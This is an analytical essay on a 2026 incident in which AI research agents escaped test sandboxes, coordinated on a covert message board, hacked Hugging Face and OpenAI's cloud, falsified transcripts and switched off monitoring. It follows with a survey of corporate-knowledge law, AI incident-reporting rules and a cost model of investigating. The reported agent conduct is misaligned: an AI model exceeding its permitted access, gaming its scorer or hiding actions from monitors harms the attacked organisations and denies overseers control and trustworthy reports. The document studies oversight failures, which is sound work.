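The next warning came after the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working late on July 4. While trying to restore it on July 5, responders found an unauthorized user account and other signs that somebody had taken administrator control.

They quickly took the compromised system offline, preserved its storage for investigation and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version without the weaknesses they had identified went into service within hours. On July 6, OpenAI told JFrog, which makes Artifactory, about the flaw. Cyber tests resumed on July 7.

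OpenAI wrote that the message board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" at that time. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that responders had identified the board by June 27. Both can be true if the responders never told those leaders about the board, or described it in a way that made it sound unimportant. OpenAI's statement covers only the leaders responsible for incidents, so it leaves open what research managers and top executives knew.

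A duty to report the compromise would have added little, because the leaders learned of it anyway. They lacked the connection between three events in six weeks. Without it, they had a server with a flaw, and they fixed the flaw. With it, they might have seen a group of models that kept looking for ways out and would probably try again. (Whether the law would add up what different employees knew and treat the company as knowing all of it is a separate question.)

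The delay also caused harm beyond network security. The agents that rebuilt the message board after July 7 had been in training while the earlier board and the internet access existed. If someone had stopped the behavior in May, OpenAI would have fixed a gap in the network and might also have avoided training a model that had learned to use that gap.

A duty to investigate could have helped in July, because it would have required somebody to check for similar earlier incidents before restarting the tests. Overload is another possible explanation, since the outage fell on a US holiday weekend, but OpenAI has not blamed staffing or workload.

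### July 8 to 13: a thousand agents and no human witness

Agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the following days in detail. The three researchers, from the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and studied about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents.

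They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, sent more than 70,000 messages and files on a new message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they were looking for a general way to fool the program that scored them. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked.

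No one at OpenAI escalated any of this because no one noticed it, although the agents' written reasoning contained clear evidence. One agent that had come across the board wrote, "We've found other agents!" OpenAI already used automated monitors to check its models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had concentrated them on the models its staff used for coding and not on research tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

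A duty to report what one has seen has no effect when nobody is looking. The two employees had warned executives about this lack of monitoring. Of the warnings, theirs might therefore have made the most difference in July, although no reporting rule could have made the executives act on it.

Better monitoring could still have missed problems. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated, making it look as if they had run different commands. The falsification the researchers saw was small in scale.

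### July 16 to 20: OpenAI connects the attack to itself

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity inside the company's systems. By then, agents had gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure. Sabin reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including sensor credentials from the monitoring tool. At first, nobody linked the alert to Hugging Face.

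The link emerged on July 20, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials and had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. OpenAI told the public the next day.

OpenAI found the lead through its own monitoring but needed information from Hugging Face to understand it. By then, a week had passed since the attack ended. An internal duty to report would hardly have shortened that delay, because no employee was withholding the explanation.

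Once OpenAI knew, it acted quickly, despite considerable disruption to its own work. It stopped ExploitGym, and by July 25 it had halted all training and use of the research model that had driven most of the attack. On the pessimistic view of reporting duties, the prospect of such disruption makes leaders prefer not to know. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the responders in June had this in mind, but the executives who answered the employees' emails did give the release schedule as their reason.

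### The changes OpenAI promised

OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". It promised to add a protocol for misaligned behavior, meaning behavior that departs from what the developer intended, to its plan for handling safety incidents. The protocol will:

- list the kinds of behavior that staff must escalate, by severity, including attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorized coordination between agents
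- set out how staff sort and pass on warnings, whether they come from automated monitors or from employees
- name the teams that must take part in the response
- settle who can pause a test, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart

OpenAI also described a new rule for its automated monitors. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This reverses the default in June, when the test kept running because nobody thought it needed to stop.

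These changes address most of what went wrong. In May, the team would have seen two kinds of behavior on the list, so it would not have had to guess their category. In June, the on-call staff would have found unauthorized coordination on the list too. In July, a named person would have had to approve the restart, though whether she would have known about May depends on how well the first two steps worked.

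The protocol is still not quite a full duty to report. OpenAI wrote that the framework will define which behaviors "require escalation", which is firmer than anything in its Raising Concerns Policy. But it mentioned no penalty for an employee who fails to escalate.

It also works only when a person or system detects the behavior. According to DT Next, OpenAI said in September that its new safeguards had failed to keep its latest model off the internet, and that a retrospective review had found other unauthorized access that nobody noticed at the time. In October, it reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, which California's attorney general later pointed out in a lawsuit, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). These findings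 reflect poorly on the safeguards, but they also suggest that OpenAI was looking harder for problems than it had in the spring.

### What outside investigators could examine

No independent investigator has published a check of OpenAI's account of who knew what. Wijk and colleagues studied why the agents behaved as they did. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's own investigation and its planned changes, and the training incidents in May were also outside their scope. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked for a review of July 7 to 13 only. Wijk and colleagues describe a slightly wider window that opened on June 26, but nearly every transcript they read was from July 7 or later. The on-call staff's decision on June 27 fell within that window, but the study did not cover the staff's reasoning.

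OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from what the researchers published. The researchers reported that, apart from the removals they disclosed, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI seems to have cooperated well. It had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice, the second time to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they had pointed out gaps.

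In a footnote, the investigators say they knew their work might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this influenced some of their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions. But if investigators in a voluntary investigation have to consider whether the company will invite them back, they have reason to fear damaging findings, as the company's leaders do.

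METR has since asked AI companies to track such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped tests or faked results.

### California's lawsuit

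California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped their testing environment and were misusing other companies' resources. Bonta blames a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety, and says OpenAI broke its own internal policies. No court has ruled on these allegations.

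"Ignored or missed" covers two different failures, since a company may notice a warning sign and disregard it, or fail to notice it at all, perhaps because nobody was looking. OpenAI's own account gives some evidence of both. The on-call staff noticed the message board in June and let the test continue, and nobody noticed the attack itself. In a newsletter later that week, Bonta chose the harsher reading and wrote that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*.

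Bonta claims that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about how safely it tested its models. He also claims that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms or endangers many people. He wants a court to order changes to how OpenAI works, make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

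The complaint also says that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that the figure is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. Some cases may have been as harmless as an agent fetching a single web page.

California Attorney General Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He says the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If he is right, OpenAI gave the state a count of incidents but withheld most of the information needed to understand them.

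OpenAI disputes this account. Pusateri said the state seemed to be singling out OpenAI for a problem every leading developer has found, CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported. He pointed to the technical report, the independent investigation, the stronger safeguards and the company's notices to affected organizations, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. He added that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to.

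The case could make companies more or less willing to look for incidents. OpenAI counted its incidents and disclosed the total, which is now evidence against it, so a lawyer at another developer might conclude that it is safer not to count. But Bonta also criticizes OpenAI for weak monitoring and for withholding details, so a company that never looked would be open to much of the same complaint.

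### Incidents that came to light later

Other developers were slow to discover similar incidents. Google, Meta and Anthropic have all revealed that their models escaped tests and attacked outside systems without the companies' knowledge, according to DT Next. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three organizations in tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). OpenAI's agents also got into Australian government websites, including a Medicare portal, in June.

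| Incident | When it happened | When the company found out | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agents on the internet | May 26, 2026 | A team saw part of it at the time; the later investigation traced the rest | August 2026 |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July 11–13, 2026 | July 20, 2026 | July 21, 2026 |
| OpenAI, Australian Medicare portal | June 2026 | After the Hugging Face attack | By November 2026 |
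| Anthropic, three organizations | From April 2026 | After the event | July 30, 2026 |
| Google, Gemini test | May 2026 | After the event | By late September 2026 |

Reviewing past activity clearly led to the discovery of the undetected internet access that OpenAI announced in September, and of much of what it now knows about May and June. It is less certain that the Medicare case was found this way, because the California Attorney General credits "OpenAI and third parties" together with identifying the incidents that surfaced after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, and Google did not know about its incident when it happened. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that OpenAI's disclosure prompted others to search their own records. The Hugging Face attack itself came to light through a new alert and a victim that had already disclosed it publicly.

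This makes it risky to compare companies by how many incidents they have disclosed. OpenAI has the largest known number. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee who refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, told the Times that the problem was partly specific to OpenAI and caused by very bad security and sloppy training, though he thought other companies were not much better. He may be right, but a developer that searches months of old logs will find more incidents than one that doesn't, so a short list can mean either good containment or little searching.

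## When the law treats a company as knowing

OpenAI's staff worked out on July 20, 2026, that the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face. But one team had seen agents on the internet in May, and on-call staff had found the agents' message board in June. A court deciding when OpenAI knew it had a problem could choose any of these dates, depending on the legal test.

The test for what a company knows also determines what its leaders gain by not investigating. Under some tests, the company avoids liability as long as the people in charge don't learn of a problem, while under others it is liable for any problem a careful company would have found.

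One hypothetical example can be run through all of them. A frontier developer is training an agent in a sandbox.

- On Monday, March 1, 2027, the agent disguises its traffic as routine software downloads, gets out to the internet and breaks into a stranger's server. Monitoring software writes an alert to a log, which nobody reads.
- On Thursday, March 4, an engineer notices that the agent has solved a task that should be impossible without internet access. She half suspects that it got out, but she doesn't open the log and tells nobody.
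- On Monday, April 12, an internal auditor opens the log, sees what happened and tells an executive.

The company plainly knows by April 12. The tests disagree about the six weeks before that.

### Actual knowledge

An organization benefits the most from ignorance when the law counts only what someone in charge actually knew. In *Gebser v. Lago Vista Independent School District* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of a Texas high school student who had a sexual relationship with a teacher and did not report it to school officials. After it came to light, she sued the district under Title IX, the federal law against sex discrimination in education.

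She lost by five votes to four. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's majority opinion, excerpted in Education Week (1998), allows damages only if an official with "authority to institute corrective measures" has actual notice of the teacher's misconduct and is deliberately indifferent to it. The principal had heard complaints about the teacher's remarks in class, but the majority thought these were not enough to alert him to a sexual relationship. The district's failure to set up the complaints procedure that federal rules required did not amount to notice either.

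The majority was so lenient because of how Title IX is enforced. Title IX is a condition attached to federal money, and the government cannot cut off the money until it has told the recipient about a violation and given it a chance to comply. The majority thought it would be odd if a private lawsuit could cost the district a large sum before anyone in charge had heard of the problem.

Justice John Paul Stevens warned in a 1998 dissent that school boards can claim immunity from damages "as long as [they] can insulate themselves from knowledge", according to an Education Week (1998) news report. Lisa Brown, a lawyer who had written a brief for the national association of school boards, replied that the standard does not encourage officials to stay ignorant, because no one wants adults to harm children.

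Brown is probably right about most officials' motives, but that doesn't fully answer Stevens. Even a well-meaning official has to decide how much to spend on a complaints procedure, and under *Gebser* a district that has one is more likely to receive the notice that makes it liable.

In the example, a *Gebser* test would protect the company until April 12. The alert reached nobody, the engineer probably lacks the authority to correct the problem on the company's behalf, and a half-formed suspicion isn't actual notice. The test therefore gives an executive a strong incentive not to look, and each layer of management between him and the log adds to it. Once someone tells him about the problem, though, the company loses that protection and he can't safely ignore it.

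### Willful blindness

Courts have long refused to let people escape liability by deliberately avoiding evidence. The Supreme Court set out the modern test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). The opinion is on FindLaw.

Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, wanted to supply fryers to an American firm. It chose a successful fryer that the French company SEB had made for sale outside the United States, without US patent markings, and copied everything but the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its design infringed any patents, but didn't tell him it had copied SEB's product. The lawyer failed to find SEB's patent and wrote a reassuring letter.

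Pentalpha was liable only if it knew that the sales it was encouraging infringed a patent. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for eight justices, held that willful blindness would do instead of direct proof of knowledge. It has two elements:

1. The defendant must personally have thought it highly probable that the fact was true.
2. He must also have done something deliberate to keep himself from finding out.

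Pentalpha acted deliberately when it had a lawyer search for patents but withheld the most useful fact, which was that it had copied the fryer. A jury could infer from the copying that Pentalpha thought the fryer was probably patented.

Failing to ask is not, by itself, willful blindness. The lower court had accepted "deliberate indifference to a known risk" as enough, but the Supreme Court rejected this standard because a "known risk" falls short of a high probability and indifference doesn't require "active efforts" to avoid knowledge. Alito's definitions separate willful blindness from recklessness, which is merely knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk, and from negligence, which is not knowing of such a risk when one should have.

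This leaves a complacent executive a lot of room to avoid being treated as knowing. An executive who orders the logging switched off because he thinks agents are probably escaping meets both elements, but one who has never asked about the logs meets neither. He is also safer if he avoids the subject early, since he can't believe an escape is highly probable until he has learned something about it.

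Employees say that OpenAI executives declined to tighten monitoring, but it would be hard to show that those executives met this test. According to the published account, the emails warned them of poor monitoring, not of a probable escape. It is also hard to call leaving the monitoring unchanged an active effort to avoid the truth.

The law probably wouldn't treat the engineer as knowing either. She only half suspected a problem, which falls short of believing that one was highly probable, and leaving a log unopened is barely an action. A prosecutor might argue that she chose not to open it because she feared what it would show, but he would need evidence of that choice, such as a message to a friend.

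*Global-Tech* may matter well beyond patents. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) noted that the Supreme Court had never before held that willful blindness can substitute for actual knowledge, and that the test could apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge. Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented, arguing that willful blindness isn't knowledge and that judges should not extend a statute by analogy. California courts interpreting a state reporting law would not have to adopt the test, but they might well do so.

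### Collective knowledge

Both tests so far depend on finding one person with a guilty mind. In a large company, there may be no such person, because the facts are spread among people who never share them with each other.

Courts normally treat a company as knowing what an employee learns on the job, at least if it bears on her duties. (*Gebser* set a stricter rule, under which an official with the power to act had to know.) In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court went further and combined what different employees knew. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000. A customer repeatedly withdrew more than that in one visit by handing a teller several checks, each for less than $10,000. The bank filed no reports, and a jury convicted it of 31 violations.

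The trial judge had told the jurors that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, another knew a second part and another a third, then the bank knew all of it. The appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning that companies divide knowledge into small components and should not escape liability because no single employee grasped the whole. But the crime also required the bank to act willfully, and the court pointed to separate evidence that the bank was flagrantly indifferent to its reporting duties. So the case doesn't quite establish that a company can commit a willful offence just because its innocent employees' knowledge adds up to the whole.

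Later courts have been wary of extending the collective knowledge doctrine. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), the government accused a contractor of concealing conflicts of interest, and the trial judge let the jury combine what different employees knew. A federal appeals court in Washington threw out the fraud verdict. It held that combining employees' knowledge can't establish that a company knowingly made a false claim, because the company might then owe triple damages even if no employee had the state of mind Congress required.

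A reporting duty is closer to the bank's case than to the contractor's, because the question is usually whether the company had the facts rather than whether it meant to deceive anyone. If a court applied *Bank of New England* to OpenAI, it could combine what one team knew in May about the internet access with what responders learned in June about the message board. The leaders responsible for incident response could then no longer use their failure to connect the events as a defense. A court that followed the 2010 decision might refuse to combine that knowledge, particularly if the claim required an intention to mislead.

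Under this test, a leader gains little by keeping teams apart, but he still gains if nobody investigates. In the example, the only relevant thing any employee knows before April 12 is the engineer's puzzling test result, so combining what all the employees know adds nothing to it.

### Reasonable grounds

British money-laundering law puts the duty on the individual and sets the bar much lower. Section 330 of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 applies to people working in regulated businesses, such as banks and accountancy firms. Someone commits a crime, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison, if:

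- she knows or suspects, or has reasonable grounds for knowing or suspecting, that another person is engaged in money laundering
- the information came to her in the course of the business
- she could identify the launderer or the laundered property, or the information might help to do so
- she does not report it as soon as practicable to the firm's nominated officer, the person it has appointed to receive such reports, or to the National Crime Agency

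"Reasonable grounds" means that an employee can be guilty without having suspected anything, if a reasonable person with the same information would have. She can't protect herself by ignoring the obvious conclusion. There are exceptions for a reasonable excuse and for lawyers who learn something in privileged circumstances. An employee who suspected nothing also has a defence if her employer never gave her the required training, though this doesn't excuse the employer.

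The threshold for suspicion is low. In *R v Da Silva* (2006), a case on an earlier money-laundering statute, the English Court of Appeal held that suspicion means thinking there is a more than fanciful possibility that the relevant facts exist, and that a vague feeling of unease is not enough.

If a law like section 330 covered sandbox escapes, the engineer would probably be in breach soon after March 4, because she has a specific reason, beyond mere unease, to think the agent got out. She would have to report this to the nominated officer even if she had not opened the log. He would commit a separate offence if he then had reasonable grounds for suspicion and failed to pass the report on to the authorities.

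An executive can still benefit from staying uninformed, because information that never reaches him gives him no grounds for concluding anything. But he can't easily keep the company ignorant, since any employee who receives a clue and doesn't report it risks prison. He can, however, make sure there are fewer clues. Section 330 covers the conclusions an employee should draw from the information she has, and she doesn't have the information in a log she hasn't read.

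### Constructive knowledge

American product-safety rules give a company's leaders the least to gain from not knowing about a problem. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, a manufacturer must notify the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a dangerous defect. This duty applies even without proof that the defect exists. The commission's regulations (16 CFR Part 1115) set out when it will treat a company as having that information.

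The time limit for reporting can start when a junior employee learns of a problem. The commission attributes information to a company once it reaches any employee who could reasonably be expected to appreciate its significance. The commission then allows, in ordinary circumstances, at most five working days for the information to reach the chief executive or whoever is responsible for reporting.

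If the company isn't sure whether the information is reportable, it may investigate, but normally for no more than ten working days. After the ten days, the commission treats the company as knowing everything a reasonable and diligent investigation would have uncovered, whether or not the company carried one out. More generally, it treats the company as knowing what it would have known if it had taken due care to check complaints and other reports.

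If similar regulations applied to the escape, the reporting period would start on March 4, because the engineer is an employee who could understand what an impossible test result might mean. A diligent investigation would have included opening the log. Even if the company were allowed the full five days and then the full ten, it would have to report by March 26, more than two weeks before the auditor finds anything. An executive who avoided looking during those weeks would gain nothing and would lose the chance to fix the problem.

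But the regulations have a gap too. They deal mainly with companies that received information, such as a complaint, an injury report or engineering data, and failed to follow it up. If the engineer had noticed nothing on March 4, the commission would find it much harder to explain when the company's ignorance became unreasonable. It would have to argue that due care includes reading one's own alerts.

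### What starts the clock for AI incidents

Lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and the EU have each chosen different wording for when a developer's reporting period begins. None of them went as far as the product-safety regulations in treating a company as knowing about a problem.

These rules apply only to events that qualify as incidents. Most of SB 53's categories of "critical safety incident" require that harm has already occurred. The exception is when a model uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk and outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior. The March 1 escape happened in ordinary training and involved disguised traffic, so this section assumes that it qualifies. A company might never have to report an escape without such disguise, however much it knew about it.

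California's SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of "discovering" it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. SB 53 does not define "discovering".

In ordinary English, a developer hasn't discovered something that sits in an unread file. The developer could even argue that it hasn't discovered a critical safety incident until someone concludes that the escape showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", which might take weeks of meetings. That reading would make SB 53 almost a pure actual-knowledge rule.

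Courts sometimes read "discovery" to cover more than actual knowledge. In *Merck v. Reynolds* (2010), which concerned the deadline for investors to sue over securities fraud, the Supreme Court held that the word includes facts that a reasonably diligent plaintiff would have discovered. A California court could read SB 53 the same way, but it would be extending a rule about deadlines for lawsuits to a statute that punishes companies. SB 53 also doesn't state this broader meaning, and federal health-privacy rules suggest that lawmakers who want it can write it into the text. Under those rules, a hospital discovers a data breach on the first day that it knew of the breach or would have known by exercising reasonable diligence.

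New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The incident rule, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027. A developer must report within 72 hours of either "a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred" or "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has.

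The reasonable-belief wording matters more than the shorter deadline. If a determination were the only trigger, a company could delay reporting by putting off the meeting where it would make one. Under New York's rule, a company that has the facts can't gain time by refusing to draw the conclusion. This is close to section 330, though a reasonable belief requires more evidence than a reasonable suspicion.

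The drafting is slightly loose because it joins the two triggers with "or" without specifying which governs when they fall on different days. A developer might claim that it can wait for its own determination. That reading would make the reasonable-belief trigger redundant, and it conflicts with the sponsor's announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, which describes a duty to report any time developers reasonably believe an incident has occurred. Repeat offenders also face heavier penalties than in California. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a large developer that fails to report can owe up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

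Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as SB 315, avoids the ambiguity in New York's law by dropping the reference to a determination. It keeps the 72 hours and the reasonable-belief trigger. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, though many of its other duties start only in 2028, as Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains.

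Both states kept California's wording for the most urgent cases, so the 24-hour deadline applies only when the developer "discovers" that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The shortest deadline therefore depends on the trigger that is easiest to avoid. The 72-hour duty still applies, which limits the effect of avoiding that trigger.

**The EU.** The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI, sets deadlines by type of harm. Developers that have signed it must send an initial report within:

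- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

These periods run from the day the developer becomes "aware of the involvement of their model in the incident". Under the Code, a developer that knows its model was involved must report even if it only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that the model led to the harm. It can't wait for a finished analysis, but it may leave gaps in the initial report if it says so. However, it isn't clear that only suspecting the model was involved counts as awareness.

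If the Hugging Face attack counted as a serious breach under the Code, the five-day reporting period would most naturally run from July 20, when OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents, rather than from July 16, when Hugging Face made it public.

The Code partly makes up for this by requiring signatories to look for incidents in outside sources, such as media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to investigate the causes and effects of serious incidents. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, gives the reason: early signs of an incident are often scattered, and may have been lost or overwritten by the time a provider becomes aware of the incident itself.

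Little official guidance explains what "aware" means. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance covers serious-incident reporting under another part of the AI Act and expressly excludes general-purpose models with systemic risk. The nearest comparison is European data-protection law, which also gives organizations 72 hours to report a breach after becoming aware of it. Regulators treat an organization as aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred. They allow a short investigation before that point and expect organizations to have systems for detecting breaches promptly.

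*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories and gives August 2026 as the date when the Commission starts enforcement. A developer that operates in all four places will in practice have to meet the shortest deadline that applies.

The table shows when each initial report on the March 1 break-in would be due, depending on which event starts the reporting period. It assumes that the escape is reportable everywhere and poses no imminent danger to life.

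| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed | If the alert counts (March 1) | If the engineer's suspicion counts (March 4) | If only reading the log counts (April 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | "discovering" the incident | 15 days | March 16 | March 19 | April 27 |
| New York, RAISE Act | a determination, or facts sufficient for a reasonable belief | 72 hours | March 4 | March 7 | April 15 |
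| Illinois, SB 315 | facts sufficient for a reasonable belief | 72 hours | March 4 | March 7 | April 15 |
| EU Code, serious cybersecurity breach | becoming "aware" of the model's involvement | 5 days | March 6 | March 9 | April 17 |

The March 4 dates are the least likely to be correct. An agent can solve a supposedly impossible task because it escaped, because someone designed the task badly, or because it found a harmless trick, so one odd result probably doesn't support a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred.

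The case would be different if a network technician had separately noticed strange download traffic that week. Each employee would have half of the evidence, and the New York and Illinois deadlines would depend on whether "the frontier developer" learns the sum of what its employees learn. *Bank of New England* raised the same question, and neither state's incident rule settles it.

### Whether an unread alert counts

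The choice between March 1 and April 12 depends on whether the law treats a company as knowing what its software has recorded. Courts have not settled this for AI incidents, and there are reasonable arguments on both sides.

The best precedent for the developer is *Intel v. Sulyma* (2020). Intel had sent an employee information about his retirement plan's investments, and he said he hadn't read it. The Supreme Court held unanimously that receiving the documents did not by itself give him "actual knowledge" of their contents, though it left Intel free to argue that he had been willfully blind. By the same reasoning, a company probably doesn't know what is in a log that none of its employees has opened.

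A court also couldn't easily treat the company as knowing about an escape just because its monitoring software detected it. American agency law treats a computer program as a tool, not as an agent whose knowledge passes to its employer. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a related problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), where two trading programs had made a deal at an absurd price. The judges had to decide whose knowledge mattered, and they looked to the person who wrote the program. Under that approach, the programmer who set up the alert knew that escapes were possible but didn't know that one had happened on March 1.

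But the Singapore court was considering a program that followed fixed rules. Some developers now use AI models to monitor other models, and a monitor might report in plain English that an agent has left the sandbox and broken into a server. It would be strange for a company to rely on the monitor's judgment when assuring the public that its tests are safe, and then deny having received the warning.

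American commercial law offers a way to hold the company responsible without deciding what software knows. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales and other business transactions, an organization has notice of something from the time it would have reached the right person if the organization had exercised due diligence. Due diligence means having reasonable routines for passing on significant information and following them. By that standard, the developer might have had notice within a day or two of March 1, because a reasonable routine would have brought a severe alert to somebody's attention.

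Applying this to the AI rules requires some interpretation. "Learning facts" and becoming "aware" both suggest a human mind, so an unread alert probably doesn't trigger the reporting deadline in New York, Illinois or the EU. California's "discovering" is slightly more likely to cover an unread alert, because courts have sometimes read diligence into the word. An alert that paged a named employee who then ignored it would be much stronger evidence of knowledge than one recorded only in a file. A court would probably also consider how severe the alert was, whether reading it was anyone's job, and how many false alarms came with it. If the system produced 5,000 alerts that day and 4,999 were false, missing the real one looks more like bad luck or bad design than an attempt to avoid knowing.

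If the law treated every recorded alert as knowledge, a company could protect itself by recording less or by raising the threshold at which its software sends an alert, and an auditor would then have no log to review. Treating unread alerts as unknown would give the company a reason to keep the log but assign nobody to read it. A diligence standard avoids both problems only if it covers the decision to monitor as well as the reading of what the monitors produce.

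Courts would also need some idea of what diligence looks like at a frontier developer, and OpenAI may have supplied one. It now expects staff to pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, so another developer would struggle to argue that leaving such an alert unread for six weeks was reasonable.

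## How liability changes the incentive to investigate

A developer has to pay someone to find out whether its agents have escaped. Whether the investigation is worth the money to the company depends on how much it would owe if it found a problem, compared with if it never looked.

Suppose a frontier developer isn't sure whether its sandbox has a gap that would let agents out to attack strangers' computers. It can pay for a thorough search. The following figures are illustrative, in millions of dollars:

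- The chance that a gap exists is 0.1.
- The search costs 1.
- Closing a gap costs 20, because the company has to rebuild systems and repeat some training.
- Reporting a gap costs the company another 10 in delay and scrutiny.
- A gap that stays open has a 0.5 chance of causing a loss of 100 to outsiders.

To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that the search finds any gap that exists and that the repair always works. A company that finds a gap either closes and reports it or does neither. It cares only about expected cost, which is the sum of each possible cost multiplied by its probability.

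For society, searching costs 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3, and not searching costs 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5. The search is worth paying for. (This leaves out the cost of reporting, since much of what a delayed company loses may go to its competitors. If all 10 were a real loss to society, the comparison would be 4 with 5, and the search would still be worthwhile.)

### The company's choice

The company's own comparison depends on the liability rule. In the knowledge-based rows, only what its leaders know counts.

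| Rule | Expected cost of searching | Expected cost of not searching | Does it search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-based liability | 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 4 | 0 | No |
| Strict liability | 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 4 | 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5 | Yes |
| Strict liability, reporting costs 25 | 1 + 0.1 × 45 = 5.5 | 5 | No |
| Knowledge-based liability, plus a fine of 25 for not searching, imposed one time in five | 4 | 0.2 × 25 = 5 | Yes |

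Under knowledge-based liability, the company wouldn't search for gaps even if searching were free, because it would still expect to pay 3 for repairs and reports. If it learned of a gap anyway, it would close it, since closing it costs 30 and leaving it open has an expected cost of 50. The rule discourages searching because it makes fixing a known gap worthwhile.

Strict liability removes the reward for ignorance only until the cost of reporting rises above 20. The company then stops searching, though it would still report any gap it happened to find, because 45 is less than 50. A regulator would therefore see a company that had never broken its duty to report, and might not realize that it had stopped looking.

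A penalty for failing to search can change the result under knowledge-based liability, but it has to be large. If the authorities catch one failure in five, the fine must exceed $20 million for the expected penalty to exceed $4 million. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation would be far too small here. Even if a developer's published safety framework promised such a search, the expected penalty for skipping it would be $200,000.

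### Adding a duty on staff

An engineer has noticed a real gap but hasn't told anyone. If the law treats the company as knowing only what its leaders know, the company expects to pay nothing, and outsiders face an expected loss of 50. A duty to report makes her tell the leaders, who compare 30 with 50 and close the gap. Society spends 20 to avoid an expected loss of 50.

However, the duty does not encourage the company to look for gaps that no one has noticed. Monitoring that would produce new warnings still costs the company 4, while leaving things as they are costs 0.

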